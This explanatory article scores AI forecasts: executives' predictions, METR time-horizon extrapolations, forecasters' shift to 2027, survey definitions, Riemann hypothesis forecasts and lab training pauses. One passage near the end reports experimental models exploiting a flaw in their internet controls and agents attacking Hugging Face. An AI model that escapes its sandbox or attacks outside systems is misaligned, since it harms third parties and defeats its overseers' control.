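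| Who and when | Claim | Basis | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Judgement | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Trend | Open until the early 2030s |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Trend and judgement | Not here, but "could" allows for that |
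| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Judgement | Missed |
| Altman, June 2025 | In 2026, systems that can "figure out novel insights" | Judgement | Met in mathematics |
| Musk, July 2025 | Grok might find "new physics" in 2026, almost certainly within two years | Judgement | Not met; runs to July 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Research intern by September 2026 | Company goal | Met, by its own measurements |
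| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Company goal | Open |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | Internal results | Exceeded in mathematics |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "More significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | Internal results | Arguably early in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | AGI in five to eight years, later shortened to two to three | Judgement | Open |

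Predicting "novel insights" sets a low bar, but the prediction was riskier in 2025 than it looks now. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5 had solved unsolved mathematical problems. By January 2026 Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, was recommending the model for testing ideas rather than as a source of authoritative answers. He still predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. He was right about mathematics and may have underestimated the progress there.

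OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" was much too cautious for mathematics. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was far from small, so the significant discoveries that OpenAI expected from 2028 arguably arrived two years early. In biology the forecast looks about right, since nobody knows yet what the ART enzyme system does.

Amodei's 2026 date is hard to score because his definition of powerful AI has so many parts. Models have met one part by proving unsolved theorems, but they don't outperform Nobel laureates in most fields or work reliably alone for weeks. His forecast about code is easier to check. AI's share of code has risen as he predicted, but more slowly. At Anthropic, which presumably uses Claude for programming more than almost any other company, the share was a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the later of his two deadlines.

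Musk's forecast for 2025 was wrong by any of the usual definitions of superintelligence, and by most definitions of AGI. His forecast about physics has seven months left to come true. Grok, his company's model, has made no widely accepted discovery in physics. On a generous reading, the gluon formula might count as new physics, but OpenAI's models found it, and it follows from a theory that physicists already had.

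### Seven doublings

METR's time horizon gives the clearest trend to extend. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year for one skilled person is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so a model should reach year-long projects after about seven more doublings.

The date depends on how long a doubling takes. METR's figures gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three months since 2024, while Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

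| Time per doubling | 500-hour project (five doublings) | 2,000-hour project (seven doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2029 | April 2030 |

An error in the starting point changes the dates less than an error in the pace. Every date in the middle row would be four months earlier if the true horizon in March was 32 hours, and four months later if it was 8 hours. In March METR corrected its method in a way that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which delays the dates by five to six weeks at the four-month pace.

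A more serious problem is that the number measures the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and few companies would commission a year of work on those odds. In METR's original 2025 study, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about a fifth as long. Growing fivefold takes 2.3 more doublings, which would move the projected dates from July 2028 to spring 2029 and from April 2030 to summer 2031.

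METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and only 5 of the 228 are as long as 16 hours, so one lucky success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR calls measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with this set. The extrapolation therefore starts where the measurements become unreliable and extends to tasks 125 times as long.

The time horizon also doesn't measure originality. METR can assign a length to a task only if people have done it or know enough about it to estimate how long it would take, so an unsolved problem has no such length. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis only eight months after METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a Claude model. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it didn't know "how to think about" systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. A model could also complete a 2,000-hour project without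 any new ideas, such as moving a bank's old software to another programming language. Year-long horizons would therefore be good evidence that AI can sustain long projects, but rather weak evidence of when it will invent new concepts.

### Why several forecasters moved to 2027

In November 2026 several forecasters brought their dates forward, largely because of one METR report. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

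METR's estimate of the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't account for the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the result may not apply to research that has neither.

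On 10 November, five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless the leading developers deliberately slowed down significantly. Less than three months earlier, its boldest forecaster, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He wrote that the new forecast left him scared, sad and angry.

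The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that many readers took as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. That November, they added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, someone might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 5% in each year from 2030 to 2040. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance only reaches 50% at the end of 2030, so a miss in 2027 would count little against the forecast.

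Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, went further. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) reports that he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overthrow governments, at about a third within a year if development continues at its present pace. His two reasons were METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that models had produced in about a month. He said this would have been a very productive decade of work.

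A one-third chance that it will happen within a year leaves a two-thirds chance that it won't. If the chance stayed at a third for each further year, the cumulative chance would pass one half after about 20 months, in summer 2028. Headlines tend to leave this out. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year", which is accurate but describes the early end of the range.

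In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why it took a METR report to convince people of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The answer is probably that outsiders had good reason to discount the labs' own claims. But since the labs had been saying this for months, the sudden move in November had more to do with when forecasters looked at the evidence than with any sudden change in the technology.

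### How much definitions explain

Other forecasters give dates decades later. The table compares the main forecasts and shows what each forecaster was predicting.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow governments | One-third chance within a year |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
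| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others, September 2026 | AI can do research projects that take months | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
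| The same, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

The dates from the two Metaculus questions, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts are medians. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The institute runs panels of experts and of "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). AI Impacts surveys published AI researchers.

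Much of the spread in projected dates comes from differing definitions. The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart. The easier question requires a system that can pass a conversation test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, and many of the extra years may be for developing the robotics to do that.

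The institute's definition is also harder to meet, but for a different reason. It covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation and takes the 90th-percentile professional as the standard. An AI system that surpassed people at mathematics, law and medicine but was poor at planning weddings would not meet it. If AI abilities remain as uneven as they are now, this kind of AGI could arrive long after most of the effects people associate with AGI. The institute's medians also leave out considerable uncertainty, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance.

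Small changes in the wording of a survey question produce very different dates, even when the definitions are close. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The group's median date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents know a lot about AI, but they evidently don't have a settled date in mind.

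Forecasters also disagree about how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats professionals in every occupation, though their definitions partly hide this. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050 if they think most occupations depend on experience that a data centre can't supply. AI Futures and Christiano think the first would lead to the second within months or a few years. The 20-year gap between their forecasts and those of the institute's panel therefore largely reflects a disagreement about what happens after AI automates its own research, and only partly one about when it will do so.

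Neither group of survey respondents had seen a machine prove a famous result when they answered. The AI Impacts survey is from the year GPT-4 came out, and the institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before or around the time OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Many respondents would probably give earlier dates today, as AI Futures and Hassabis now do.

### The Riemann forecasts

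Metaculus had a question about when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved, by a human or a machine. In July 2025, the median of 65 forecasters was April 2044, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075. These figures appear in a list of related questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The proof came three and a half years before the early end of the forecast range.

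That November, a different Metaculus question gave an even later date for Riemann, December 2059, which appeared in a list beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The same page showed a forecast of September 2031 for the next solution of any Millennium problem and a 38% chance that AI would be the solver. The two Metaculus forecasts for Riemann differed by 15 years, which suggests that neither group of forecasters had much evidence.

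The often repeated claim that forecasters still expected 2035 a week before the proof comes from the chart for the main question, which Mowshowitz reproduced. The chart also shows that the median was still in the 2040s in July 2026, so it moved roughly a decade earlier in four months but remained much too late. Mowshowitz points out that many users never return to update their predictions, so the people paying attention in November probably expected a date earlier than 2035. But he doesn't think they expected anything close to 2026.

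Experts did no better. In December 2025, Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would work through thousands of conjectures within a few years and settle a few famous ones. That forecast held up very well, and was if anything too slow. In January he estimated, according to The Decoder, that AI could solve only 1 or 2% of open problems with little human help. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes second-hand, Tao said in mid-October 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and gave the date as "maybe 2050". The proof of the hypothesis appeared 35 days later.

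The signs were hard to read even shortly before the event. In August, after Claude had made progress on a related question about prime numbers, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week before. As far as anyone could tell, this was true. A model can go from no visible progress to a complete proof in weeks, so a forecaster who waits for partial results will get very little warning.

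A few people did predict the right year. Matt Schwartz bet in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. He won $200 at even odds from Daniel Litt, the mathematician who had praised the unit distance result in May. An X user called Myk wrote in July 2026 that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The correct date was probably luck, because the same post predicted that Gödel's theorem would be overturned the following February.

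Some forecasters had been too slow and then overcorrected. On a real-money market, the implied chance that the P versus NP problem, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50% within a week. The market also implied a 16% chance of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low.

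Some of these questions may stay open for years because of their wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. Alpöge steered Claude and hasn't yet written a paper that a journal could publish, so the most famous proof of the century so far may not count. The Clay Institute hasn't decided about its own prize either, its president told the BBC, as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

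### Benchmarks beaten early and jobs not replaced

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low as well. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's performance on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best model reached 50% in June 2022, close to the score they had forecast for three years later. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when a machine could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them in 2022.

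More recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions about 2025 and found that the median prediction was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. The respondents were an unusual group, whom Epoch characterizes roughly as junior AI professionals who worry about the technology, and half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has a broader panel, says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who expect AGI soon have therefore done well on short-term questions lately. This gives their longer forecasts some credibility, but a person can predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about what high scores will lead to.

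Predictions that machines would match people in general ability have a longer and much worse record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023.

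For the past five years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI where a computer can mark the answer, and company leaders have mostly overestimated it where the standard is a whole job or a whole person. Part of the difference is that people remember bold failures and forget dull ones. But the standards also differ, because a test score can rise when a model improves at one thing, while a machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at everything the job involves. How to read a date for "new science" therefore depends on which of these it resembles. Solving open problems in mathematics resembles a test, while curing a disease involves many people doing different jobs.

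### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Most forecasts depend on a condition that headlines leave out. AI Futures' date assumes no significant deliberate slowdown, and AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These conditions made little practical difference while nobody was slowing down, but in 2026 several developers paused some of their work, and prominent people inside the labs began asking for more pauses.

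The pauses so far have been short. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped training again in September, when experimental models exploited a flaw in its internet controls, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the models no longer had internet access when training resumed. OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and brought out GPT-6.2 less than two months later.

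The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped on those days, the extrapolated date would move only from July to August 2028. The real effect was probably smaller, since some research continued and OpenAI moved most of the chips freed by its August restrictions to other models.

Only a much larger slowdown would matter. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven, a 43% cut in pace, and stayed there for years, the 2,000-hour date would move back by 21 months. A one-year halt would delay it by at most a year, and perhaps less, because chip factories would keep producing and the labs would resume with more computing power.

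Pachocki's proposal of a common limit would work differently, because it would restrict how capable a model may be without restricting how fast developers may approach that limit. Dates for systems below the limit would stay much the same. Dates for systems above it would depend on when the developers agreed to raise the limit, which can't be predicted from trends in AI research.

Labs could also keep building models but stop releasing them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on an Axios report of 24 November, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt. Keeping a model in-house delays when the public finds out what it can do, but not when it exists. The Riemann proof already came from a version of Claude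 that outsiders couldn't use. If labs routinely withhold models, a forecast could come true months before anyone outside the lab could check it.

Forecasts may also affect whether people slow down. Christiano gave his one-third estimate while asking the labs to suspend some research on making AI more capable. The estimate assumed that development would continue at its present pace, so if the labs did suspend that research and superintelligence didn't arrive within the year, this wouldn't show that the estimate had been too high. Critics would have to work out how much less training the labs had done than they otherwise would have, using figures for computing power that the labs don't publish.

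As of early December, the pace hasn't obviously changed. Altman had endorsed the idea of a common limit, but on 1 December he told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's next class of models would help people discover new science, and that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed". He named no specific discovery, so it will be hard to judge in a year whether he was right.
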